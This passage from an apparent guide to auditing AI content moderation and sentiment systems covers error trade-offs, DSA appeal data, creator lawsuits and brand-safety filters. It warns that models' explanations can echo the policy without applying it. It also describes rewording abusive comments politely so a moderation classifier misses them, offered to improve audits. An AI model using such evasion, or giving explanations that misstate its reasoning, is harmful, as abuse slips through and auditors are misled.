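### What a better prompt changed

Chance and Chang reran the systems that accept written instructions with a fuller prompt, in which they defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the model to assume the writer belonged to the group. Agreement with the annotators improved for GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation service and Gemma 2, a general model from Google, but fell for Llama 3 and the fourth general model, WildChat.

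The annotators had the assumption about the writer from the start, while the models got it only in the second prompt, so part of any improvement may come from the assumption itself. A fair comparison has to give annotators and models the same information, and that should be the information the platform's system would have in practice.

ShieldGemma gained the most. After the researchers added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed slurs were not a violation, its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well it found reclaimed posts without mislabelling derogatory ones, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model had not become much better at telling the two apart. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were 0.15 and 0.13 respectively. Because the model had flagged too many posts before,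 lowering its estimates overall corrected many errors, much as raising the threshold for flagging would have.

The models' explanations can mislead an auditor. With the fuller prompt, the explanations repeated words from it, such as "pride" and "low opinion", and referred less to the post's content. An explanation that quotes the policy doesn't show that the model applied it. The auditor should compare decisions before and after any change to the prompt, separately for reclaimed and derogatory posts.

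### Fewer wrongful flags, more missed abuse

Both kinds of error harm Joel, so a change that reduces one can still leave him worse off. In the earlier example, raising the platform's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 cut the number of harmless captions by gay parents that it flagged from 60 to 6 in every 1,000. Suppose that, of 1,000 abusive comments aimed at gay parents, the classifier catches 700 at the lower threshold and 450 at the higher one. The change then spares 54 captions but leaves up 250 more abusive comments. If a report gave only the drop in flagged captions, the change would look like a clear success.

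The auditor can report the false positive and false negative rates at each threshold, but the rates alone don't show which threshold is better, because wrongly deleting a video and leaving an insult visible harm creators in different ways. The creators who bear both harms should have a say in the choice. A lower false positive rate may also help them less than it seems to if the missed abuse drives them away.

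Setting a higher threshold for captions than for comments would help Joel, since most of the abuse he receives is in the comments. It would not help gay viewers, whose friendly comments would still be subject to the stricter threshold.

The trade-off between the two errors applies within a single classifier, but a better classifier can reduce both. On Civil Comments, Perspective had lower rates of both errors than OpenAI's service. That comparison may overstate Perspective's advantage, because Jigsaw published the dataset and may have trained Perspective on similar comments. On SBIC, Amazon's service had lower rates of both errors than Perspective.

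Abusers can also exploit a service that relies on particular words. Achara and Chhabra had GPT-3.5 reword comments, changing "You are a bad man", for example, to "You are not a good person". After the rewording, the share of comments about sexual orientation that OpenAI's service flagged changed by 32 percentage points. People checked 200 harmful comments after they were reworded and found that only 19 had become harmless. An audit of missed abuse should therefore include politely worded insults.

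### Disagreement about the right label

All these error rates depend on labels, and people disagree about them. When the two researchers in Hartmann's team reread the services' supposed mistakes, they judged that between 2% and 13% of the texts labelled harmless were hateful, depending on the service, and they were often unsure. Two linguistics students who labelled 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues agreed on 85% of them. But both wanted to keep most sentences, so they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46.

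The evidence suggests that an audit can show a service is wrong even though people disagree about some labels. For Civil Comments, Hartmann and colleagues used only texts on which all annotators had agreed, and Google's service still flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. The two students, despite their disagreements, would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that the moderation models flagged, although the sample deliberately included many on which the automated systems disagreed.

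Reclaimed slurs are harder to label because the same sentence may be affectionate from one writer and an attack from another, and the text alone may not show which. The annotators in Chance and Chang's study could answer only because they were told to assume something about the writer, and even then they did not always agree. Knowing that the writer belongs to the group may not settle the label either, since some members use the slurs to insult each other. If five annotators split three to two, a majority vote marks as correct a label that two of them rejected.

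The auditor can keep the disagreement visible by reporting error rates with and without the disputed texts. Suppose five gay parents label 1,000 captions by gay parents, and five straight parents label 1,000 by straight parents:

| | Gay parents' captions | Straight parents' captions |
|---|---|---|
| All five annotators say harmless | 900, of which 18 flagged (2.0%) | 960, of which 10 flagged (1.0%) |
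| Three or four say harmless | 60, of which 30 flagged | 20, of which 8 flagged |
| Majority says harmless (both rows) | 960, of which 48 flagged (5.0%) | 980, of which 18 flagged (1.8%) |

When a majority vote decides which captions are harmless, the service is 2.7 times as likely to flag a harmless caption if a gay parent wrote it. Some of that difference comes from captions whose labels are debatable, so the platform could reasonably dispute that part. For captions that nobody thought harmful, the ratio is still 1.9, which the platform can't attribute to disagreement over the labels.

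## What wrongful moderation costs creators and sellers

An audit can show that a moderation service flags too many harmless posts, but the cost of a wrong flag depends on the penalty. Suppose Joel posts a video every day and earns $100 in advertising from each. If the platform wrongly removes one video, or leaves it up but pays him no advertising revenue (demonetisation), he loses $100. If it also halves his audience for a month, he loses another $1,500. If it closes his account, he can ask an independent dispute body to review the decision. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives an average wait of 65 days for such a review, in which time Joel would lose $6,500.

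### Removed posts and listings

The best figures on wrongful removals come from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users appeal a platform's decision to the company and then to an independent body. In the law's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the companies, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* puts the reversal rate for the second half of 2025 at 39.1%, calculated from the largest platforms' own filings. Services that list products had much higher rates: 67.1% at Amazon, 90.3% at Google Shopping and 93.5% at SHEIN. Some sellers may have won by sending missing documents, so a reversal does not necessarily mean the original decision was wrong.

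A reversal rate covers only the decisions that users choose to appeal, so it can be much higher than the error rate for all decisions. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of the complaints it resolved, yet it also reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions proved correct when checked, according to Global Dating Insights. At that accuracy, 24 of every 1,000 removals would be wrong. If the 24 users affected appealed, along with 28 whose posts were correctly removed, TikTok would reverse 24 of 52 decisions, or 46%.

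YouTube reversed only 9.6% of the decisions users complained about. It may make fewer mistakes, review complaints more strictly or receive more weak ones. It also suspended users 1.5 million times for filing "manifestly unfounded" complaints.

Independent reviewers disagree with the platforms more often, though they see far fewer cases. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 52% of the nearly 600 removals where it could examine the content. For removals under rules on restricted goods and services, which matter most to sellers, it overturned 65 of 100. Across all kinds of dispute, including complaints about abuse that a platform had left up, the overturn rate was 59%. It rose to 74% in the year to September, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

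Some published rates are higher, probably because they include default decisions, which the user wins because the platform did not send the content. Maynard reports that 85.5% of out-of-court decisions in late 2025 went against the platform. At Appeals Centre Europe, 72% of decisions in the year to March were defaults, and counting them would raise its rate from 59% to 88%.

A wrongful removal can last for months. In one of the body's cases, a Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the photograph followed Meta's rule on blurring nipples. Meta restored it in March 2026, after the body ruled for the photographer.

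All these reversals are evidence that products in use make mistakes. The published figures do not compare groups of users, so they are not evidence of bias. They also do not measure lost income.

### Reduced reach

Lower reach is harder to prove than a removal, because the post stays up and the platform may not tell the person who posted it. The most detailed public review covers Meta's moderation during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta commissioned it from BSR, a business and human rights consultancy, which published its findings in September 2022.

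Meta wrongly removed posts and counted the removals as strikes against the accounts. Depending on the rule, strikes could push an account's posts lower in people's feeds, make the account harder to find in a search or stop it creating advertisements. Meta told users about the search limits but not about the lower placement. A false strike stayed on the account unless the user appealed.

Meta's data indicated that the company wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. It had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, which also helps explain why it missed more violations in Hebrew. BSR judged that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, and the training labels came from reviewers who did not always know the dialect or its context. Annotators' labels similarly passed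 on a bias against African American English to classifiers.

The review found what it called unintentional bias and no sign that Meta had intended to harm any group. This is second-grade evidence, bias in a product in use, but it has a large gap because nobody knew what share of posts in each language broke the rules. The number of wrongful removals per user is also not a false positive rate. If Arabic speakers posted twice as much about the conflict, they would have twice as many wrongful removals per person even if the risk for each post were the same.

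The review also cannot attribute every fall in reach to strikes, because Meta had deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared posts in the region, and faults on Instagram had affected stories worldwide on May 5 and 6. The review did not measure lost income, so any loss to Palestinian businesses remains a hypothesis.

According to *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* (Sissons, 2022), Meta agreed to carry out 10 of the 21 recommendations in full and four in part. It had already launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech, but was still assessing whether it could send Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect.

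### Access to sponsors and advertising income

Creators also earn money from sponsors, and a filter can interfere with this income before they post anything. In July 2021 Ziggi Tyler tried to update his profile on TikTok's Creator Marketplace, which connects creators with brands. The system rejected "Black Lives Matter", "Black success" and "I am a Black man" but accepted "Pro-white" and "supporting white supremacy", according to *TikTok’s algorithm misreads creator’s pro-Black profile as a threat* (Smith, 2021). Tyler then ran what was in effect a paired test by naming other groups, and the Marketplace accepted "Asian lives matter", "Latino lives matter" and "Arab lives matter", according to *TikTok algorithm stops user from posting about BLM in viral video* (TheGrio, 2021).

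TikTok apologised and fixed the error. It told the Daily Dot that a filter for phrases typical of hate speech had wrongly ignored word order. Ignoring word order does not explain why the filter also rejected the single word "Black", unless the filter combined it with other words in the profile.

Tyler's test is evidence of the second grade, and it is unusually clear because the phrases differed so little. To reach the third grade, the case would need evidence that he or another creator lost a sponsorship because of the filter.

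In *Newman v. Google*, a 2020 suit, Black and Hispanic creators alleged that YouTube used AI to limit or prevent income from their videos because of their race or viewpoint, MediaPost reported. They also alleged that a Google employee had admitted in 2017 that the algorithm discriminated against certain groups. Google denied it.

The creators' main evidence was a chart comparing 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted ones by supposedly white creators. The law professor Goldman explains why the judge rejected it in *Court Doesn’t Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly*. Some of the "white" creators were large corporations, and some of the plaintiffs' videos seemed to deserve more restriction than the videos they were compared with. Only a few good comparisons remained, and without knowing how YouTube treated those creators' other videos, the judge could not tell discrimination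 from ordinary error. He dismissed the case in August 2023, on the plaintiffs' sixth attempt. Stempel (2023) reported in *YouTube defeats racial bias lawsuit by Black, Hispanic content creators* that the judge did call it plausible that the algorithm could discriminate by race.

Goldman wants the bar for such claims to stay high. He argues that there is no baseline of unbiased moderation to compare against, and that any group could find a statistician to produce a low p-value. Correcting for multiple comparisons partly addresses the p-value problem. For a baseline, an auditor with the platform's records could calculate each group's false positive rate on freshly labelled videos. An outsider who sees only public videos can't do this, so creators may be unable to prove even a real bias.

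LGBTQ+ creators also sued over demonetisation, in *Divino Group v. Google*. The court held that Section 230, a US law that protects websites from many claims over users' content, barred their claims under California's discrimination and unfair competition laws, according to Law Street Media's *Court Stands by Dismissal Ruling in Favor of Google and YouTube*. Goldman reports in *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube* that the trial court dismissed the rest of the case in July 2023. Section 230 can defeat a claim whether or not the moderation was biased, so the outcome is not evidence that YouTube treated these creators fairly.

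The EU figures do not fill the gap, because neither the European Commission nor Maynard separates restrictions on payment from other decisions. A new dispute body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), has accepted demonetisation cases since September, but only if the platform acted because it considered the content illegal. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms. If demonetisation follows the same pattern, few demonetised creators will qualify.

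### Suspended accounts

The clearest evidence of lost income comes from small businesses that depend on Instagram or Facebook. In 2025 Meta disabled three accounts belonging to Enticknap, a business owner in Margaret River, Australia, and sent her an email that mentioned child sexual exploitation. She estimated that she lost 80% of her bookings in the run-up to the wedding season because of the wrongful suspension (*‘No clear explanation’*).

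Meta also twice locked out Amy Friend, who uses Instagram to advertise and sell quilting patterns in Massachusetts. Boston 25 News' *Back in Business* reports that dozens more users described the same problem and that the state attorney general's office confirmed a rise in complaints. More than 500 people contacted the BBC about wrongful bans, according to TechRound, and some had lost business pages.

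Enticknap's case is documented harm, although the 80% is her own estimate and booking records from earlier years would make it more reliable. Neither her case nor the other lockouts show bias, because nobody compared the risk across different groups.

Meta restored several accounts after the BBC asked about them. It admitted wrongly removing some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. In July 2026 a spokesman blamed older tools for five bans that the New York Times had reported, according to The Next Web (2026). By then more than 60,000 people had signed a petition for explanations and human review.

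Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that suspensions often affect queer and progressive accounts, and critics accuse Meta of censorship. Without suspension rates for comparable accounts, bias remains an allegation.

Few suspended users get an independent review of the evidence. By March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe had received more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, of which over 5,000 fell within its scope. It examined the content in fewer than 150 cases and overturned 35% of those suspensions. In most of the others, the platform did not supply the post that led to the suspension. Users in that position can win by default, but the platform does not have to follow the decision, so a seller who wins may remain locked out.

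On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding, and the company has four months to simplify how users challenge decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Ströbele Romero (2026) argues in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that unjustified suspensions remain an unsolved problem.

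### Which system made the decision

Even a proven mistake may have come from a word list, an image model or a human moderator rather than a language model. The removal of the Czech photograph was a decision about an image, and an accusation of child sexual exploitation may also come from a system that examines pictures. In May 2021 Meta hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results, though many people used it for one of Islam's holiest mosques. BSR traced the error to an outsourced Meta worker who had copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade.

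EU law gives users a little help by requiring a platform that restricts a post or account to state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and whether it used automated means (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026). Online platforms also send these statements to a public database, which has one field for automated detection and another for automated decisions, each with two or three preset answers (*When Transparency Falls Short*, 2026). An entry marked "automated" could refer to a list of banned words or a large language model. Because the statements are sent without personal data, an auditor cannot use the database to compare groups of users.

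None of the main cases combines a measured difference between groups with a measured loss of income:

| Case | What made the decision | Bias between groups | Lost income |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's Creator Marketplace, 2021 | A phrase filter, according to TikTok | Shown by comparing phrases in the live product | Hypothesised |
| Suits against YouTube, dismissed in 2023 | Unknown; the creators blamed algorithms | Alleged, not proved | Alleged, not proved |
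| Meta's Arabic and Hebrew moderation, 2021 | Classifiers, people and a hashtag list | Found in internal data, without true violation rates | Not measured |
| Business accounts on Meta, 2025–2026 | Automated tools of unknown type | Not measured | Documented in at least one case, by the owner's estimate |
| Reversals under the DSA | People and many kinds of software | Not measured | Not measured |

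An auditor working for the platform can use its logs to settle the question. For each disputed decision, she should ask for the name and version of every model that scored the post, the scores and thresholds, any word-list matches, and what any human reviewer saw and did. If only the text score crossed its threshold, she can rerun the text with the identity term changed.

The platform also needs to keep a working copy of the model. In the *Newman* case, the judge gave little weight to alleged statements from 2017, partly because the algorithm might have changed completely in the four years before YouTube promised equal treatment.

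An outsider has only rough ways to find out what triggered a removal. Joel could post the same caption with a plain picture, then the same video without a caption, and see which one the platform removes. But he could lose his account over a second violation, and the platform may treat a new test account differently.

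## Testing brand sentiment scores and advertising filters

Joel can see when a platform removes his video, but if an app scores Mireille's reviews too low, she sees only fewer orders. Similarly, when a filter marks a news site's pages as unsafe for advertising, the site sees only that advertisers aren't bidding.

### From reviews to a business decision

A sentiment system scores each text separately, and another program combines the scores for each product or brand. Mireille's app averages the scores of all her reviews. Other systems calculate the share of texts labelled positive. The auditor has to combine scores the same way the company does, because a bias can affect one figure and not the other. If the word "Haitian" lowers a review's probability of being positive from 0.95 to 0.70, the average probability falls, but the review still counts as positive.

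Companies use sentiment scores to rank products, follow customer feedback or watch a brand's reputation on social media. Some software also rates influencers for advertisers. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of a tool that gave creators a "family friendly rating". The tool used a list of bad words rather than a language model, and it was systematically biased against LGBTQ creators because the list included "queer" and "gay". The difference between word lists and language models matters even more for advertising filters.

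### Measuring the shift in the average

An auditor can test whether the app underrates Haitian restaurants by changing the cuisine in real reviews and measuring how much the average score changes.

1. **Collect reviews of many restaurants.** Include reviews that never mention a cuisine, because they count towards the average too.
2. **Swap one thing at a time.** "The best Haitian food in town" can become "the best Italian food in town". A review that praises griot, a Haitian dish of fried pork, would no longer make sense, so leave it out. To test personal names, change the waiter's name. To test dialect, have native speakers rewrite the whole review.
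3. **Compare swaps with other swaps.** Put ten cuisines into each review in turn, and compare the score for "Haitian" with the average for all ten. The untouched review is a poor baseline, because any edit can make a text slightly unnatural and change its score.
4. **Calculate the shift for the whole business.** Multiply the average change by the share of reviews it applies to:

shift in the business's average = (reviews with the sign / all reviews) × average change in those reviews

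5. **Recalculate the ranking.** Remove the estimated shift from every restaurant's average, not only Mireille's, and see who moves.

A company's name can also affect its score. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simple test for prompted models. The model rates a sentence about financial results from 1 to 5, once with the company's name in the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two ratings is the bias for or against that company.

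An auditor won't think of every word that shifts scores. In *Identifying and Measuring Token-Level Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Language Models with Prompts*, Garg, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) looked for such words by adding a neutral word to the end of a review 5, 10 or 15 times and checking whether the predicted sentiment changed. They found a sentiment bias in 39% of 400 supposedly neutral words. Real reviews don't repeat words this way, so the method is best for finding suspicious words, which the auditor can then test with ordinary swaps.

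### Cuisines and countries

In 2017 the developer Robyn Speer built a sentiment classifier from ready-made parts and published the steps in ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. The classifier learned from a list of positive and negative words, each represented by an embedding from web text, and correctly classified 95% of the words held back for testing. Scores above zero meant positive sentiment, and scores below zero meant negative. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, but replacing "Italian" with "Chinese" lowered the score to 1.41, and "Mexican" lowered it to 0.39. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47.

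Speer had seen the same problem in an experiment with restaurant reviews, where Mexican restaurants got lower scores for no good reason. The tutorial doesn't give figures for that experiment, and the classifier was much simpler than BERT because it averaged the scores of single words.

The problem persists in fine-tuned language models. One popular version of DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, is fine-tuned to classify text as positive or negative. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, warns of biased predictions on its information page, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*. The model gives "This film was filmed in France" a 0.89 probability of being positive, but only 0.08 if the country is Afghanistan. Hugging Face advises users to test the model thoroughly for their own purpose.

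Many users may need that advice, because the model had 3.7 million downloads in one month of 2023, according to *Annals of AI bias* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. In tests the post discusses, the model rated Indian food 86% positive but Cantonese food and barbecue 98% negative. Sentiment analysis is supposed to detect the feeling the writer meant to express, as the post points out, and someone who suggests going out for barbecue presumably likes it.

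These examples prove that the bias exists, but they probably exaggerate its effect on a business. The film sentence, like the templates without emotion words, has few other cues, and a classifier with two labels can't label it "neutral".

### Names in real tweets

Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, used real texts instead. They took 8,891 random English tweets, found the personal names with a program and replaced them with common names from 15 countries, making 50 versions of each tweet per country. They then ran the tweets through four widely used classifiers, for sentiment, emotion, hate speech and offensive language.

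The most striking result is that Moroccan names increased the number of tweets labelled "anger" by 60%. The summary of the paper attributes this to "country names", but the experiment changed people's names, not the names of countries. It is also a result for the emotion classifier. The sentiment classifier reacted much less, and in a different pattern:

| Names inserted | Change in tweets labelled "anger" | Change in tweets labelled negative | Change in tweets labelled positive |
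|---|---|---|---|
| British | +2.7% | +5.4% | −4.6% |
| Indian | +8.7% | +7.9% | −4.4% |
| Spanish | −0.4% | +6.0% | −6.5% |
| Moroccan | +60.3% | +4.2% | −5.2% |

Moroccan names added fewer negative labels than British names did. Moroccan names could therefore cause a serious problem for a company that tracks anger about its brand, while one that tracks only positive and negative posts might hardly notice it.

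Names from every country made the sentiment scores more negative than those of the original tweets. Barriere and Cifuentes suggest this was probably because the altered tweets were a little unnatural. The auditor should therefore compare "Haitian" with other inserted cuisines.

### Other languages and current models

Some of Mireille's customers may write in French, and a classifier that is fair in English may not be fair in other languages. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) adapted the sentences of the Equity Evaluation Corpus to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. They trained classifiers on Amazon product reviews to give scores from 1 to 5, then subtracted the score for the minority version of each sentence from the score for the majority version. The classifiers showed bias in all four languages, generally more than in English.

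Classifiers built on BERT-type models were less biased overall than simple ones trained only on the reviews. The simple German classifier sometimes changed its rating from "very positive" to "very negative" when the person in the sentence was replaced with a member of a minority, whereas the BERT-type model made many smaller changes. Some classifiers were biased against men. Since changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, an auditor should also look at the individual changes.

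More recent models still make lopsided errors. In *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026) prompted three models from early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to classify 500 French and 500 Japanese Amazon reviews. Half the reviews in each language were positive, based on the customers' star ratings. In French, each model correctly classified 99.2% of the negative reviews but only 91.6% to 94.4% of the positive ones. Most of the misclassified positive reviews contained a word such as "mais" (but) or "problème", typically because a satisfied customer had mentioned a flaw.

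For a business with mostly happy customers, these errors lower the score. If 90% of a restaurant's French reviews are positive, GPT-5.4's error rates would produce a measured positive share of 0.9 × 91.6% + 0.1 × 0.8%, or 82.5%. With its Japanese error rates, the share would be 85.2%. This is weak evidence that French businesses are worse off than Japanese ones, because GPT-5.4 missed 21 of 250 positive reviews in French and 14 of 250 in Japanese, a difference that could easily be due to chance (z = 1.2). The study did not test English, so it can't show whether a French review of Mireille's restaurant would score lower than an English one.

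Dialects need their own tests. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that nearly all the models tested linked dialect speakers to negative traits. But a model with this bias can still correctly score a dialect speaker's review of a meal as positive, so Mireille's auditor has to test the review scores directly.

### Whether a small shift changes a ranking

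Suppose 60 of Mireille's 200 reviews name the cuisine, and the classifier scores each of them 0.2 too low on the scale from 0 to 4. Her average falls by 60/200 × 0.2, or 0.06. If her customers' true average is 3.20, the app measures 3.14.

If the app promotes every restaurant above 3.0, nothing happens. If it ranks restaurants, the effect depends on how close her competitors are:

| Averages of the five other restaurants nearby | Mireille's place at 3.20 | Her place at 3.14 |
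|---|---|---|
| 3.31, 3.19, 3.17, 3.15, 3.02 | 2nd | 5th |
| 3.45, 3.38, 3.05, 2.96, 2.81 | 3rd | 3rd |

Rounding can also enlarge a small shift. If the app displays one decimal place, customers see 3.1 instead of 3.2.

The bias of 0.06 is slightly smaller than the chance variation in an average of 200 reviews, which is typically about 0.07 if individual reviews have a standard deviation of 1. But the bias doesn't shrink as Mireille collects more reviews, and it also lowers the score of every other Haitian restaurant on the app. If the classifier also raises an Italian competitor's average by 0.03, the gap between the two restaurants' scores changes by 0.09.

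A paired test can detect the shift easily. If the differences between the paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average shift of 0.2 across 60 reviews is about three times what chance would typically produce.

None of these studies links a biased sentiment score to a business's lost revenue, so Mireille's lost orders remain a hypothesised harm even if her auditor proves that the app scores "Haitian" too low. To measure any loss, the app's operator could rank restaurants by corrected scores in a random half of its delivery areas for a month, then compare Haitian restaurants' orders in the two halves.

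### When a language model recommends the brand

Customers increasingly ask an AI assistant where to eat or what to buy, so a brand can also lose business because of what the model associates with it. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024) had four models, including GPT-4o, fill in blanks in sentences about global brands such as Nike and local brands from 15 countries. The models tended to choose positive words for the global brands and negative words for the local ones. This happened even when the sentences said only "a global brand" or "a local brand", so it wasn't simply because the models had rarely read about the local brands.

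A different question reversed the result. When the prompt named the buyer's country and gave both brands the same price, GPT-4o recommended the local brand 75% of the time. Llama 3 and Mistral also usually chose the local brand, but Gemma chose the global one 77% of the time.

The language of the question also affects which brands a model recommends. *The Language Blind Spot* (2026) compared answers in English with answers in the home languages of 65 European brands. Asking in the home language raised the share of answers that recommended a leading local brand by 80 percentage points, compared with 15 points for a global brand. How favourably the models described the brands changed much less. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which every answer to a question in the local language included a local supplier. An audit that measures only tone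 would miss a brand's main problem if models never mention the brand to customers who ask in English.

A model's country of origin can also affect which brands it mentions. *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, when answering English questions, Chinese models mentioned Chinese brands 97% of the time, while other models did so 31% of the time. For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked three models more than 2,000 questions. Gemini and GPT clearly favoured American brands and places, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced.

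Small differences in ratings can decide such recommendations. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models a list of ten skincare products with identical details, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials, but its advantage disappeared when an invented brand had a slightly better rating. Chu and Hou estimate that an extra 0.075 stars would be enough for the invented brand to be chosen half the time, although Claude's choices were much harder to change than those of the other two models.

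Mireille's shift of 0.06 is nearly that large, on a scale of the same width. If an assistant compared her restaurant with an otherwise equal one, she could lose the recommendation because of a biased average. This extrapolates from skincare to restaurants, and the study measured the models' choices, not sales.

### How advertising filters work

Advertisers use filters to keep their advertisements away from pages about subjects such as violence or drugs, a practice known as brand safety. There are two main kinds of filter:

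- A **word list** blocks a page if a listed word appears, often in the page's web address. An advertiser or its agency writes the list, and the filter ignores the context.
- A **page classifier** reads the text and assigns the page to risk categories. DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) sell such ratings, which combine language software with hand-written rules.

Most web advertising space goes to the highest bidder in an automatic auction while the page loads. If the page fails an advertiser's test, the advertiser's software does not bid. The publisher then sells the space to someone else, often for less, or fails to sell it.

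A word list and a language model can both filter the same page, so a publisher may not know which one cost it the ad sale. An auditor has to distinguish them, because most of the evidence of lost income concerns word lists and so can't show whether a language model is biased.

### What word lists cost publishers

The best-known estimates come from CHEQ (2019), a company that sells a competing filter and commissioned a study with the University of Baltimore. The researchers calculated that word lists blocked 57% of neutral or positive articles on news sites. At two LGBTQ publications, PinkNews and The Advocate, the figure was 73%, according to 41NBC's *Ad blacklists cost LGBTQ news sites revenue, study says*. Many lists included neutral words such as "lesbian" and "bisexual". CHEQ also estimated that overblocking cost US news publishers $2.8 billion in 2019, but it calculated this loss from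 the rate of blocking instead of observing it.

Such a calculation can overstate the loss if it ignores replacement advertisements. Suppose a filter blocks 370,000 of a site's million advertising spaces, which would have sold for $10 per thousand. If the site sells the blocked spaces to other advertisers for $4 per thousand, it loses $2,220, not $3,700.

In Digiday's *Black-owned publishers say they still suffer from discriminatory keyword blocklists, miscategorized content*, publishing executives reported that filters sometimes blocked 15% to 37% of their traffic. One lifestyle site lost advertising on an article about a Black fashion shoot because of the words "Black" and "shoot". An advertiser blocked another site entirely because its name contained "bomb", which can be slang for "excellent". The publisher discovered this halfway through the campaign and needed almost a week to resolve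 it. The campaign underperformed, and the advertiser did not renew.

The lost renewal, attributed to a word list, is close to documented harm, though the evidence is one executive's account and the advertiser may have had other reasons. In another article, Digiday's *‘Time to put their money where their mouth is’*, executives at mainstream news sites estimated that they lost 10% to 30% of their advertising revenue, so overblocking affects mainstream publishers as well as minority ones. To show bias, an auditor would need to apply the same advertisers' lists to both kinds of publisher and compare the share of harmless pages blocked.

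In a test without real advertisements, IAS and the news agency Reuters applied a typical word list to pages that IAS's own classifier had rated suitable for advertising. The list would have blocked 54% of these pages in the news section and 4% in the lifestyle section, according to AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories*. Word lists may now be less common. IAS told AdExchanger that word lists alone block only 0.25% of the advertisements it handles, but a Reuters manager said that most advertisers seemed to use extensive lists.

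Both could be right, because the 0.25% covers IAS's entire business and the blocking may be concentrated on news sites. IAS also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it sells the classifier it recommends instead of word lists.

### Do page classifiers do better?

DoubleVerify told Digiday that it trains its algorithms not to give too much weight to words that have a different meaning in slang, and that a single word deciding a page's rating "simply doesn't happen". It also gives publishers tools to see why advertisers avoided a page. After the company began helping a network of Black-owned publishers label individual pages instead of whole sites, nearly 15% more of the network's advertising space became available.

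Independent evidence on the classifiers' accuracy is less reassuring. Smith and colleagues collected ratings by DoubleVerify, IAS and Oracle for 3,219 articles on well-known news sites. Of these, 44% had been marked unsafe in some category by at least one company. The three companies disagreed on 42% of the articles that all of them had rated. Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement, was 0.35, far below the usual minimum of 0.67. Oracle had put a New Yorker article about Black identity in the crime category.

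One bad label doesn't establish a pattern. The study did not set out to compare groups, but its data allow a rough check. IAS marked 18 of 30 articles (60%) from The Root, a Black news site, as unsafe, almost the same as the 62% for all the general news sites it rated. But with only 30 articles, the true rate for The Root could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The ratings also don't show whether the articles were harmless, or whether anyone withheld an advertisement, since each advertiser chooses which categories to avoid.

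An auditor could get a better answer by applying the steps of a moderation audit to several hundred articles from Black, LGBTQ and general news sites. To connect a wrong rating with lost income, the auditor would also need records of the bids that advertisers withheld.

The filters also fail to block some unsafe pages. Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology* found a company's advertisements on pornographic pages, although the filter supplier had told the company that its campaigns were completely safe. Loosening a filter for every page could therefore help publishers but harm advertisers.

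### The position of US regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, has acted against the large advertising agencies over brand safety, but its concern is political viewpoint. In September 2025, it let Omnicom buy a rival agency on the condition that Omnicom not withhold advertising because of a publisher's political or ideological views, unless an individual client expressly asks it to (FTC, 2025). Omnicom also can't withhold spending because of a publisher's diversity programmes or use broad lists of excluded publishers, according to Marketing Dive.

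In April 2026 the FTC (2026) and eight states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of agreeing on common brand safety standards that cut off money to sites labelled as misinformation. The agencies settled, and a court approved the orders. Havas settled in June, the last of the six largest agency groups to do so, according to MediaPost (2026).

Critics object that the FTC is interfering with lawful choices. In comments quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*, the think tank TechFreedom warned that the Omnicom order could discourage protected editorial judgments. Smith and colleagues want the industry to adopt common definitions of unsafe content so that ratings become more consistent. The orders make this harder because they bar the agencies from agreeing on common standards among themselves.

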